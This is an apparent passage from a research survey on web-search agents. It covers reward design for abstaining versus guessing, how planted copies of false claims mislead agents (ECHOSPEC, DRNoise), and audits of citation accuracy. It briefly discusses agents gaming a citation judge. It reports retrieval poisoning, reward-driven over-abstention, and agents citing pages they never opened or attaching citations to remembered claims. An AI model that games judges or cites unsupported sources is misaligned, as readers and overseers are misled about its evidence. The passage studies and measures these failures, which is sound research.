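The main results of both projects are less likely to be due to gaming. BrowseComp has reference answers, so an agent cannot raise its accuracy there by fooling a judge of citations. The reward design also limits the gain from fooling the judge, since a wrong answer earns 0 and evidence contributes at most 0.3. DR Tulu's citation scores do depend on a model's judgment, but the test used Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than the judge from training, so a trick would have had to work on both.

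Neither reward covers everything a reader would want from a citation. Zhang and colleagues' judge checks only the facts in the question, so an agent is not penalized for adding an unsupported remark. Both judges check claims only against the text the agent retrieved, so a claim can pass even if an unread part of the page qualifies it. This may be why DR Tulu scored so well for citation precision yet smoothed most of its main conclusions in Singha Roy and colleagues' tests.

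## When to stop searching: missing evidence and repeated false claims

After each observation, a browsing agent can search again, answer or abstain. Most training gives it no reason to abstain. WebGPT had no command for reporting that a search had found nothing useful, and an agent trained with Search-R1 receives no reward unless it answers.

### Why exact-match rewards never favour abstention

An exact-match reward gives 0 for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever the agent has any chance of being right. For example, an agent that has found nothing but has a 2% chance of guessing correctly receives an average reward of 0.02 by guessing.

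This reward also gives the agent too little reason to check an answer. Suppose its candidate answer is 60% likely to be right. One more search has an even chance of confirming the candidate for certain. Otherwise, the candidate's chance of being right drops to 20%, and the agent has no better candidate. Under exact match, the expected reward is 0.6 whether or not the agent searches. If a wrong answer loses a point, the expected reward for answering now is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Searching first raises it to 0.5, because the agent earns 1 half the time and can abstain the other half.

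In general, let a right answer earn 1, abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

This is more than 0 only if p > λ/(1 + λ).

| λ | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0% |
| 1 | As much as a right answer earns | 50% |
| 3 | Three times as much | 75% |

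An agent that is 60% sure should therefore answer when λ is 1 and abstain when λ is 3. The rule works only if the agent's estimate of p is roughly right. An agent that mistakes eight copies of a claim for eight independent sources will greatly overestimate p.

### Eight copies of one false claim

In *ECHOSPEC*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) planted such copies in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They used 1,114 multi-step questions, each with a known passage that states the answer. For each question, a language model wrote short passages that asserted the same plausible wrong answer in different words and gave no evidence for it. The passage with the correct answer stayed in the collection. Agents could make up to four searches, each returning three passages.

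One question asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, who entered publishing in 1887, but the planted passages gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 searched for Flannery once, received three of the planted copies and answered 1890.

The researchers tested five general models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven agents that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. Eight copies of a false claim overturned 58–73% of previously correct answers. Of the questions it had answered correctly, Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 46% with one copy, 63% with three and 69% with eight. The larger model did no better in the Qwen2.5 family, where the 7-billion-parameter version switched on 61% and the 32-billion-parameter version on 63%.

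These percentages cover a minority of the questions, because the task was hard for such small models. Search-R1 answered 26% of all the questions correctly before the researchers added anything, and 7% after they added eight false copies. In the main comparison, eight copies of the true answer raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. The agents seem to have given whichever answer the copies contained.

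### How the copies hide the evidence

Eight copies can fill the results of two searches and most of a third, and few agents search that many times. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the original collection and 1.91 with eight false copies added. It stopped equally early when the copies were true.

Yang and colleagues then separated the runs that retrieved the original passage from those that did not. The table covers runs with eight false copies in the collection, on questions that each agent had previously answered correctly.

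| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Retrieved the original passage | Gave the false answer after retrieving it | Gave the false answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search training | 20% | 31% | 70% |
| Trained with exact match | 31% | 34% | 82% |
| Trained with a penalty for wrong answers | 22% | 25% | 85% |

Agents that saw the original passage were far less likely to follow the copies, and eight copies misled them about as often as one did. The main problem is therefore that agents stop searching before they find the passage. This comparison alone doesn't prove that, because agents may have found the passage more often on easier questions.

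Allowing more searches did not help; with a limit of eight, Search-R1 still made about two. When the researchers forced it to make at least three and removed passages it had already seen, it found the original passage in 29.5% of runs instead of 14.0%, but the share of correct answers it abandoned fell only from 64% to 56%.

Some extra searches only confirmed the mistake. One question asks who wrote a song that Brandi Carlile performs. The answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the copies named his twin, Tim, who plays in the same band. Search-R1 used its second search to look up "Tim Hanseroth", found that he was a songwriter for Carlile, and answered with his name.

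### When the evidence is missing

The researchers also removed all the evidence by hiding the passage that stated the answer and any others they found that revealed it. The correct response was then to abstain, which the prompt allowed.

Before search training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of exact-match training, that rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs. The reward encourages this drop because λ is effectively zero.

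The original 47% overstates how well the untrained model recognized missing evidence. Every model in this test abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Exact-match training mostly removed a general willingness to abstain rather than an ability to notice missing evidence. A prompt can restore that willingness. Search-R1 almost never abstained with its own prompt, but when told that it could, it abstained on 37% of the questions without evidence and 30% of those with it.

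### Training an agent to look further

Yang and colleagues' remedy, EchoSpec, trains the agent on altered versions of the collection, each with a known correct response. Adding copies of the original passage, a true claim or a false claim doesn't change the correct answer. If the researchers change the answer in the original passage, the agent should report the new one, and if they delete the passage, the agent should abstain. The true and false claims differ only in the answer they state, so the agent can't learn to recognise a false claim by its style.

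In the first stage, the smaller model learns to imitate example searches produced by a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model receives a hidden note listing the articles that lead to the answer, which the smaller model doesn't get, and produces searches that continue past the copies. Software keeps an example only if it reaches the evidence and the right answer or, when there is no evidence, abstains after at least three searches. It also rejects any example that searches for an article from the note before the question or an earlier result has mentioned it.

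The second stage is reinforcement learning with the following rewards.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives the right answer after retrieving the original passage | 1 |
| Gives the right answer without retrieving it | 0.25 |
| Abstains when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Abstains when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.1 |

With λ at 0.1, an agent that has the original passage should answer if its chance of being right exceeds 9%. Without the passage, a right answer earns less, so the threshold rises to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or 29%. The agent doesn't know whether the evidence is missing, but if it suspects so, the full point for abstaining correctly gives it a further reason to abstain. A separate bonus rewards it for retrieving the original passage and the articles leading to it. This bonus doesn't depend on the answer, so it encourages searching without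 favouring guessing or abstaining.

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels λ when a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers. Suppose that two of six attempts abstain and four are wrong. With λ at 0.1, the rewards are 0 and −0.1, and the advantages are +1.41 for the abstentions and −0.71 for the wrong answers. With λ at 3, the advantages are the same. When the researchers tried standard GRPO with λ at 0.1, the agent was soon abstaining on 61–79% of the questions it could have answered. They therefore subtracted the mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

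| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers overturned by eight copies | Original passage found | Right answers with eight copies | Abstained when evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search training | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Exact-match training | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec, first stage only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| EchoSpec, both stages | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

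The last three columns cover all the questions, not just those the agent had answered correctly before, so the untrained model found the passage less often here than in the earlier table.

Both stages helped. Without the small penalty, the agent abstained on only 21% of the questions with missing evidence. The training also worked with two other models and with two search methods that the agent had not used before. On seven ordinary sets of questions, EchoSpec answered 34.9% correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. But when EchoSpec did answer, it was right more often than Search-R1, 47.1% of the time. Search-R1 gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions that EchoSpec declined to answer.

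With TrustRAG, an existing filter that removes clusters of similar passages, the copies overturned 22.8% of correct answers, a lower share than with EchoSpec. But only 9.4% of answers were right, because removing false passages does not retrieve the true one. In the Hearst example, the filter removed the copies, but the agent found nothing about 1887 and abstained. With EchoSpec and TrustRAG together, the copies overturned 12.8% of correct answers, and 19.0% of all answers were right.

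With eight copies, EchoSpec alone still missed the original passage about three times in four. It abstained on 38% of the questions without evidence and 28% of those with evidence, so it was still poor at telling the two apart. A version based on Llama-3.1-8B did better, abstaining on 53% and 25% respectively.

EchoSpec may also have learned something about the copies' wording. Copies written by the model that wrote its training examples overturned 19% of its correct answers, compared with 39% for copies written by an unfamiliar model. Almost all of the gap came from runs in which it did not find the original passage.

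The models were small. In the controlled collection, every question had one passage that the researchers treated as authoritative, and the false claims came without evidence. On the live web, a false page may include invented evidence, and its owner can try to raise its search ranking. EchoSpec also learns to accept edits to the original passage, which is a mistake when the edit is vandalism rather than a genuine update.

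### Making the reward depend on difficulty

Another way to encourage abstention is to reward it directly. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstention r, an agent should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds r. This is the same rule as before with λ = r/(1 − r), so a reward of 0.5 for abstaining is equivalent to λ = 1.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *To Answer or to Abstain* that a fixed reward for abstaining works badly. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B without first showing it examples, a reward of just 0.05 led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions. To maximize its expected reward, it should have answered whenever its chance of being right exceeded 5%. They point out that abstaining is much easier than a search of several steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards may also have contributed, because it makes a reward of 0.05 count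 as much as one of 0.9 when no answer in the group is right.

Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. They first measure s, the share of attempts in which an ordinary version of the agent gets the question right. The reward for abstaining is then 1 − s<sup>γ</sup>, where γ is a setting they call courage. With γ at 0.2, the reward is 0.13 for a question that the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 for one that it gets right 5% of the time. During training, the reward falls if the agent abstains more than expected and rises if it abstains less.

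After imitating 5,000 example searches, a model trained without a reward for abstaining answered 55.2% of questions correctly and almost never abstained. With AWA-RL, it answered 52.9% correctly and abstained on 19.2%, giving about 23 fewer right answers and 157 fewer wrong ones per thousand questions. A fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining reduced wrong answers by a similar amount but lowered accuracy to 48.8%.

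AWA-RL was not this cautious in Yang and colleagues' tests, where it never abstained when the evidence was missing. The test was somewhat unfair, because AWA-RL had trained with up to 20 turns but was allowed only four searches. On one of the two question sets, about 60% of its runs ended with a request for a fifth search. But even with eight searches, it abstained less than 1% of the time. Eight copies of a false claim also overturned 62–67% of its correct answers.

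The training may explain this. The reward depends mainly on how hard a question was beforehand, not on what the agent finds during the search. Zhang and colleagues also removed questions that the agent never got right, so it had little practice with questions that have no answer to find. They also warn that basing the reward on past success might make the agent abstain more often on questions about minority cultures, which models tend to know less about.

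### Telling copies from independent sources

Yang and colleagues build on *Evidence Laundering* (Zhou and others, 2026). They report its finding that deep research agents without special training treat paraphrased copies of a false claim as independent support. Zhou's team reduced the effect with a filter that groups pages with the same underlying structure. A filter of this kind made almost no difference in the EchoSpec tests, probably because the copies there had no common template.

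*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models heavily discount a message that repeats an earlier one exactly. Paraphrases are harder to detect, and different wording doesn't prove that two reports are independent. A model's prior knowledge of the subject can help. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), language models judged claims about invented people, with little evidence beyond the reports themselves, and accepted lies almost as often as truths.

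According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), telling a model to count copies only once can also make it give too little weight to evidence that is not a copy.

A more careful test is to check where each source got its information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* instructs a language model to trace each cited source to its "evidence root", such as an interview, an experiment or a dataset. Ten newspapers that reprint one press release share a single root, so citing all ten provides no more evidence than citing one, while two reporters who each interviewed a witness have separate roots.

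Even separate roots can share an error. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives the example of two datasets that sample the same population. It also notes that people who want their reports to look independent can hide or falsify their sources.

### Stronger models and a single false document

Models much stronger than those in the EchoSpec study are also easy to mislead. *DRNOISE* tested several on 100 tasks about fictional business records. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to Brindle Components, but no single document states this. The researchers added one trade-publication article naming Orison Fabrication.

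| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

The study dates from July 2026, so it can't show whether later models do better. A second agent program, MiroFlow, also failed when running GPT-5.4, falling from 70% to 22%. Finished products may have the same weakness. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open research agents and Google's Gemini Deep Research with misleading documents written for each task. In their reports, the agents sometimes endorsed the false conclusions. Defences before and after the research reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

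The false document shortened the search, as the copies did in the EchoSpec study. GPT-5.4 made 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16% of runs instead of 45%. It retrieved at least one true record in every run. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, it solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it.

In two of three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer even though its searches had returned records that contradicted it. Agents can also use evidence poorly when nobody has planted a false document. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues found that many agents gathered enough evidence but failed to turn it into a well-grounded answer. They describe the strongest group of systems as overconfident and some of the weaker ones as more aware of their limits.

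The DRNoise tasks favour the false document because it is the only one that answers the question outright. Relying on a clear summary is often reasonable, and the agent had no particular reason to suspect this one. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a true report that also stated the answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. But it still switched to the false answer on 29 of the 81 questions it had originally got right.

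The apparent quality of the source mattered less than it should have. When the false claim came from a trade publication, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84% of the tasks it had previously solved. The figure was 83% when the claim came from an official audit, and 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post that stated it with some hesitation.

A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28. Two more specific instructions, which told it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. The researchers wrote these two knowing that the summary was false, so the results show that GPT-5.4 can check a summary when told what to look for. A user who doesn't know that a false summary exists would have little reason to write such an instruction.

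## How often citations fail in current systems

Published failure rates for citations range from under 1% to more than 75%. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers count as a failure and how they test for it.

### How an audit works

An audit takes finished reports and tests their citations one by one. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, use a typical procedure. An ordinary program splits each report into sentences and pairs each sentence with its links. It then downloads the linked pages and runs three tests on every pair:

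1. Link Works checks whether the address returns readable content.
2. In Relevant Content, a language model judges whether the page is on the same topic as the claim.
3. In Fact Check, a language model compares the claim's facts, numbers and dates with the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them or leaves them out, or if the judge is unsure.

Suppose a report says a bridge opened in 1931 and cost $2 million, and links to a history of the town. If the page loads and gives the year but not the cost, the citation passes the first two tests and fails the third.

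A claim can be true even when its citation fails. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent that reported a roughly correct efficacy figure for a COVID-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but linked to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. An audit of finished reports can't show where such a mistake began, so Hirsch and colleagues traced errors back through each agent's inputs.

### Where audits go wrong

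Auditors cannot always read the page an agent cited. Onweller and colleagues count a page behind a paywall as a broken link. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) leaves about 15% of its collected links out of the calculations that needed the page's text, because those links could not be read. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) leaves out pages whose servers refused access. An automated browser check found that 99.7% of such pages were live, so counting them as broken would have been a mistake. A page can also change or disappear between the agent's visit and the audit.

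The judge may receive only part of a page. For the topic test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, which is about half of an average web page by Anthropic's estimate and about 1% of a research paper in PDF form. They give no limit for Fact Check. If the same limit applied there, the judge would have failed correct citations whose evidence came after the first 5,000 characters.

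The rule for which sentences a citation covers can change the result even more. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences, which report when a bridge opened, what it cost and who designed it. The only link comes after the last sentence, and the linked page contains only the designer's name. If a link covers only its own sentence, the citation passes. Onweller and colleagues also apply the link to the uncited sentences before it, which gives three pairs of sentence and citation, only one of which passes. This is fair if the agent meant the link to cover the whole paragraph. Otherwise, the audit counts two citations the agent never made as failures.

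The distance allowed between a claim and its citation matters less for models that cite every sentence. Zhang and colleagues varied this distance in their test of answers about medical guidelines. As they increased it, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims counted as cited rose from 47.7% to 86.3%. GPT-5 mini's share was 100% at every distance.

Auditors usually test each citation separately, and *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that this understates the support for claims that combine several pages. Other tests are too lenient. The precision test in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, passes a source that supports only some of the claim's key points.

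The judge is another source of error. On 100 cases, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels, where 1 would be perfect. Amani and colleagues found 93% agreement for their judges. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but do not report how often they agreed with it. When Jeong replaced the judge with a model from a different family, the measured share of citations pointing to the wrong paper fell from 15.9% to 10.6%.

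### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues published their audit in May 2026. They gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from two existing tests, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Passes Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
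| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, but fewer than half of its citations passed Fact Check. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than the older Opus 4.5. The three open models produced a cited report in only 17–40% of attempts.

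The set contained 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of 1/30, so each model may have answered only about 30 of them. A few unusual reports could then move a model's score by several points. The large gap between the topic test and Fact Check appears for nearly every model and is probably not due to chance, though some of it may come from the errors described above.

### Whether more searching makes citations worse

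Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic. The table shows the share of citations that passed Fact Check.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
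| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has collected too many pages mixes up their facts or credits them to the wrong source. They see the same effect in the main results, where the models that cited most tended to be less accurate, though those models also differ in many other ways.

GPT-5.4's results do not fit this explanation well, though Claude's smaller and steadier decline fits better. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 tool calls, 9 points between 10 and 100, and 20 points between 100 and 150. Ten calls should not overload a model that can hold hundreds of pages in its context.

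Some of these percentages may also come from very few citations. Onweller and colleagues don't give the counts, but 78.6% could be 11 citations out of 14, and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. If GPT-5.4 passed on 11 of 14, its true pass rate with two calls could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. Its decline is too large to be due to chance alone, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

The reports probably changed too. An agent that can search only twice may write a few general sentences that the pages it found clearly support. With 150 calls, it can write a longer report with more dates, figures and comparisons, each of which can fail the citation check. The pass rate would then fall even if the agent handled its sources equally well. A longer report may also have more uncited sentences before each link and more claims that combine several pages, both of which this audit scores harshly.

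The agent may also add facts from memory and cite whatever page is at hand. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this with small open models by changing the answer in every passage a model received, so a model that still gave the original answer must have remembered it. The four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of these remembered claims, about as often as to claims they took from the passages. Every passage cited for a remembered claim stated something else. Remembered claims were a minority, however, and the test did not vary the amount of searching.

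Some agents cite pages without opening them, as Claude Sonnet 5 mostly did in tests by Singha Roy and colleagues. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) found the same behavior in all 18 reports by an agent running that model. This could explain why citations fail, but it would explain the decline only if agents opened a smaller share of the pages they cited as they searched more.

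Other results show that a model can read or write a lot of text without making many citation errors. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) put a median of 67 abstracts into Claude Sonnet 5's prompt at once, and only 5% of the abstracts the model cited contradicted its claims. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, OpenAI's deep research agent wrote by far the longest reports, averaging 142 statements, and had the smallest share of unsupported statements.

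The results show that more searching went with a lower pass rate for these two agents, but not why. A better test of overload would have the model write about the same facts each time and add only irrelevant pages to its context.

### Links that never existed

Rao and colleagues studied a simpler failure, links to pages that do not exist. They tested links from reports that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench and looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They classed a failed link as stale if the archive had a copy, because the link had once worked, and as hallucinated if it had none.

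Depending on the system, 5–18% of links failed and 3–13% were hallucinated by this definition. Of the links from the two deep research agents, 10.7% were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with web search. This difference comes entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links and had a hallucination rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the average for ordinary models, so the comparison doesn't show that deep research causes more invented links.

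Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because the archive never saved some real pages. Amani and colleagues used a similar method on citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and classified 1–2% as hallucinated. Some of the links classified as hallucinated had come from the agents' search results. Search engines rarely return addresses that never existed, so at least some of these pages were probably real.

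How researchers count links to a single website can affect the measured failure rate more than the choice of model does. In a second test, which used expert-written questions, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links failed. Reddit, which blocks many automated checks, accounted for 18% of the model's links. Rao and colleagues checked some of the Reddit links by hand and then counted them all as working. Counting them all as failures would have raised the rate to 26.7%. Failure rates also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of links failed on mathematics questions and 17.4% on medical ones.

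Broken links are fairly easy to fix because software can detect them without evaluating the claim. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links before they finished their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10–20% of links, most of which were live or merely blocked. Its benefit also depended on the model's ability to act on the results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept suggesting links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

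### Why other audits give different figures

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, found much lower failure rates than Onweller and colleagues, whose questions came partly from the same test. Du and colleagues used a language model to extract each statement with its link and remove pairs that repeated the same fact from the same page. They then used a separate call to the model to judge whether the page supported the statement. For four deep research products, 78–90% of citations passed. Across all the systems tested, including ordinary models with search, the range was 39–94%.

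In this procedure, the model decides which statement belongs to which link, so there is no rule that a link covers earlier uncited sentences. The judges and the systems also differed, so it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) reports that most systems' citation accuracy, on the same measure, also fell when the questions were worded to make stricter demands.

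Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited public products in August 2025 with 303 questions, over half of them on controversial subjects. They judged whether each listed source supported each statement, then compared the results with the citations the system had made. This comparison gives citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement. A statement counts as unsupported only if no listed source supports it, whether or not the system cited that source for the statement.

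| Deep research product | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

Du and colleagues' test a few months earlier had found citation accuracy of 90% for Perplexity and 81% for Gemini. The products may have changed, but some of the later figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. The unsupported share covers only statements relevant to the question. If 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate and 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support, nearly all the accurate citations must have been on statements the judge considered irrelevant. Gemini's figures imply that each report cited about 28 sources but contained only about five citations, and the paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% instead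 of 50.3%. These figures are therefore weak evidence for ranking the products.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, contains 100 research tasks. Experts wrote an average of 39 grading criteria per task, and about five of those criteria concern citing the right primary sources. Systems scored 42–65% on the citation criteria. A report with accurate citations could still lose points for citing a news article instead of a company filing, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 35% of the citations failed.

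Perplexity's own product came first in this test, which used tasks from Perplexity users. The company sent tasks back for revision if its product scored above 90% on them, which worked against its own product. Overall scores depended heavily on the judge. The top system got 70.5% from Gemini 3 Pro, 50.4% from GPT-5.2 and 75.5% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three judges ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order.

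An agent can also score low because it hardly cites anything. In *DREAM* (2026), two open research agents scored 4.8 and 1.0 out of 100 for citations, mainly because they rarely linked a claim to a source. The agent that scored 4.8 still covered three quarters of the key information, which suggests that it lacked citations rather than good research.

Amani and colleagues count every claim in a response, including those without a citation. Only 30–46% of claims had support from the citation directly after them. Many of the rest had support from a citation elsewhere in the response. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% had support only from a page the agent had retrieved but not cited. An ordinary audit would count some of these as failures even though the agent had found evidence for them. At least 15–20% of claims had no support from any retrieved page. In ChatGPT's responses, those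 claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

### What is known about newer models

Developers have released stronger models since Onweller and colleagues' audit, and most evidence on them comes from narrower tests. Zhang and colleagues included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in their test but gave the models the relevant documents, so the test did not measure how models cite pages they have to find. Singha Roy and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with web search, but they measured claim smoothing, which an ordinary citation check can miss.

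### What searching improves

Searching helps models cite works that exist. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web access. The five models released in 2026 invented a paper in 35.3% of responses and got every detail right in 31.8%. A typical mistake was to name a real paper and its first author correctly but invent the other authors. In Jeong's test, where agents could search biomedical databases, 0.7% of 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real paper. The tests differ in other ways, and 50 of the 69 passages had originally contained an invented reference, so some may have had no obvious paper to cite. Even so, search probably accounts for much of the difference between the two results.

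Sun and Peng made a more direct comparison by giving the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, different amounts of evidence. They asked it for the magnetic order of 18 materials, meaning the pattern in which their atoms' magnetic moments point. The model answered six times for each material under each of three conditions: from memory, from the abstracts returned by one search, and as an agent that could search repeatedly and read papers.

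The researchers score citation integrity from 0 to 1 for the sources behind each reported order. A real paper whose abstract supports the claim gets full credit. The score for an order is 0 if any of its sources does not exist, is retracted, comes from a suspicious publisher or has an abstract that contradicts the claim.

| Evidence | Citation integrity | Correctness of the answer | Cited abstracts that contradict the claim |
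|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.425 | 0.536 | 17% |
| One search | 0.812 | 0.743 | 5% |
| Full agent | 0.867 | 0.874 | 7% |

A single search produced most of the improvement in citations. The further gain from the full agent could be due to chance, since its 95% interval (−0.014 to 0.139) includes zero. The agent's extra searching and reading improved the accuracy of its answers more than it improved the citations. When the model worked from memory, it often gave titles that matched no paper the researchers could find. Choosing from a list of real papers removes this most obvious kind of failure, because the model no longer has to remember titles.

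The measure may understate the benefit of reading, because the judge saw only abstracts. It could not confirm a detail that the agent had found in the full text, or detect that the full text contradicted a claim. The judge was also wrong on 8 of 31 difficult cases, usually because it accepted a specific claim when the abstract made only a general one. Sun and Peng repeated the experiment with three newer models. The full agent had the highest average overall score with each, but with two of them its lead over memory was small enough that it could be due to chance.

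Searching does not always make answers more accurate. Amani and colleagues took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search and reran them with search turned off. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29.

### Failure rates compared

The percentages in this table are failure rates. The last two rows are scores, for which higher is better.

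| Failure | Source | Systems tested | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link does not work | Rao and colleagues | 10 systems from 2025 or earlier | Error or no response | 5–18% of links |
| Link never existed | Rao and colleagues | The same 10 systems | Broken, with no archived copy | 3–13% of links |
| Link never existed | Amani and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek | Similar classification | 1–2% of citations |
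| Page is off topic | Onweller and colleagues | 14 models available by May 2026 | Relevant Content | 4–39% of citations |
| Page does not support the claim | Onweller and colleagues | The same 14 models | Fact Check | 23–76% of citations |
| Page does not support the claim | Du and colleagues | 4 deep research products, 2025 | One judgment per statement and link | 10–22% of citations |
| Source does not support the statement | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 5 deep research products, August 2025 | Citation accuracy | 21–50% of citations |
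| Real paper does not support the claim | Jeong | Agents with biomedical databases, 2026 | Two different judges | 11–16% of citations |
| No retrieved page supports the claim | Amani and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek | All claims, cited or not | At least 15–20% of claims |
| Expected primary sources are missing | *DRACO* | 7 systems, early 2026 | Weighted criteria met | Score of 42–65% |
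| Source is missing, unsuitable or contradicts the claim | Sun and Peng | Claude Sonnet 5 | Citation integrity, from 0 to 1 | 0.425 from memory, 0.812 with one search, 0.867 for the full agent |

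## Whether references help people judge answers

A citation that doesn't support its claim does less harm if the reader notices. Readers can check the cited page, which is usually easier than finding out whether the claim is true. If an answer says that a bridge opened in 1931 and links to a history of the town, the reader only has to find the date on that page, rather than find a source and decide whether to trust it. Liu and colleagues argued for citations on these grounds in their 2023 audit of search engines, but warned that people may not bother to check.

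Readers who don't open a cited link may still take it as a sign of good evidence, in which case it makes both true and false claims more convincing. Higher trust in cited answers therefore doesn't prove that references help. They help only if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even careful checking can miss an error, since GopherCite's source on Red Bull supported the false answer.

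### What links do to trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether links raise trust when the answer stays the same. They had 4,927 US adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews in spring 2024. The answers covered nine questions, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Each person saw one of six versions of the page, assigned at random. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the trust score was the average of these ratings. They also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

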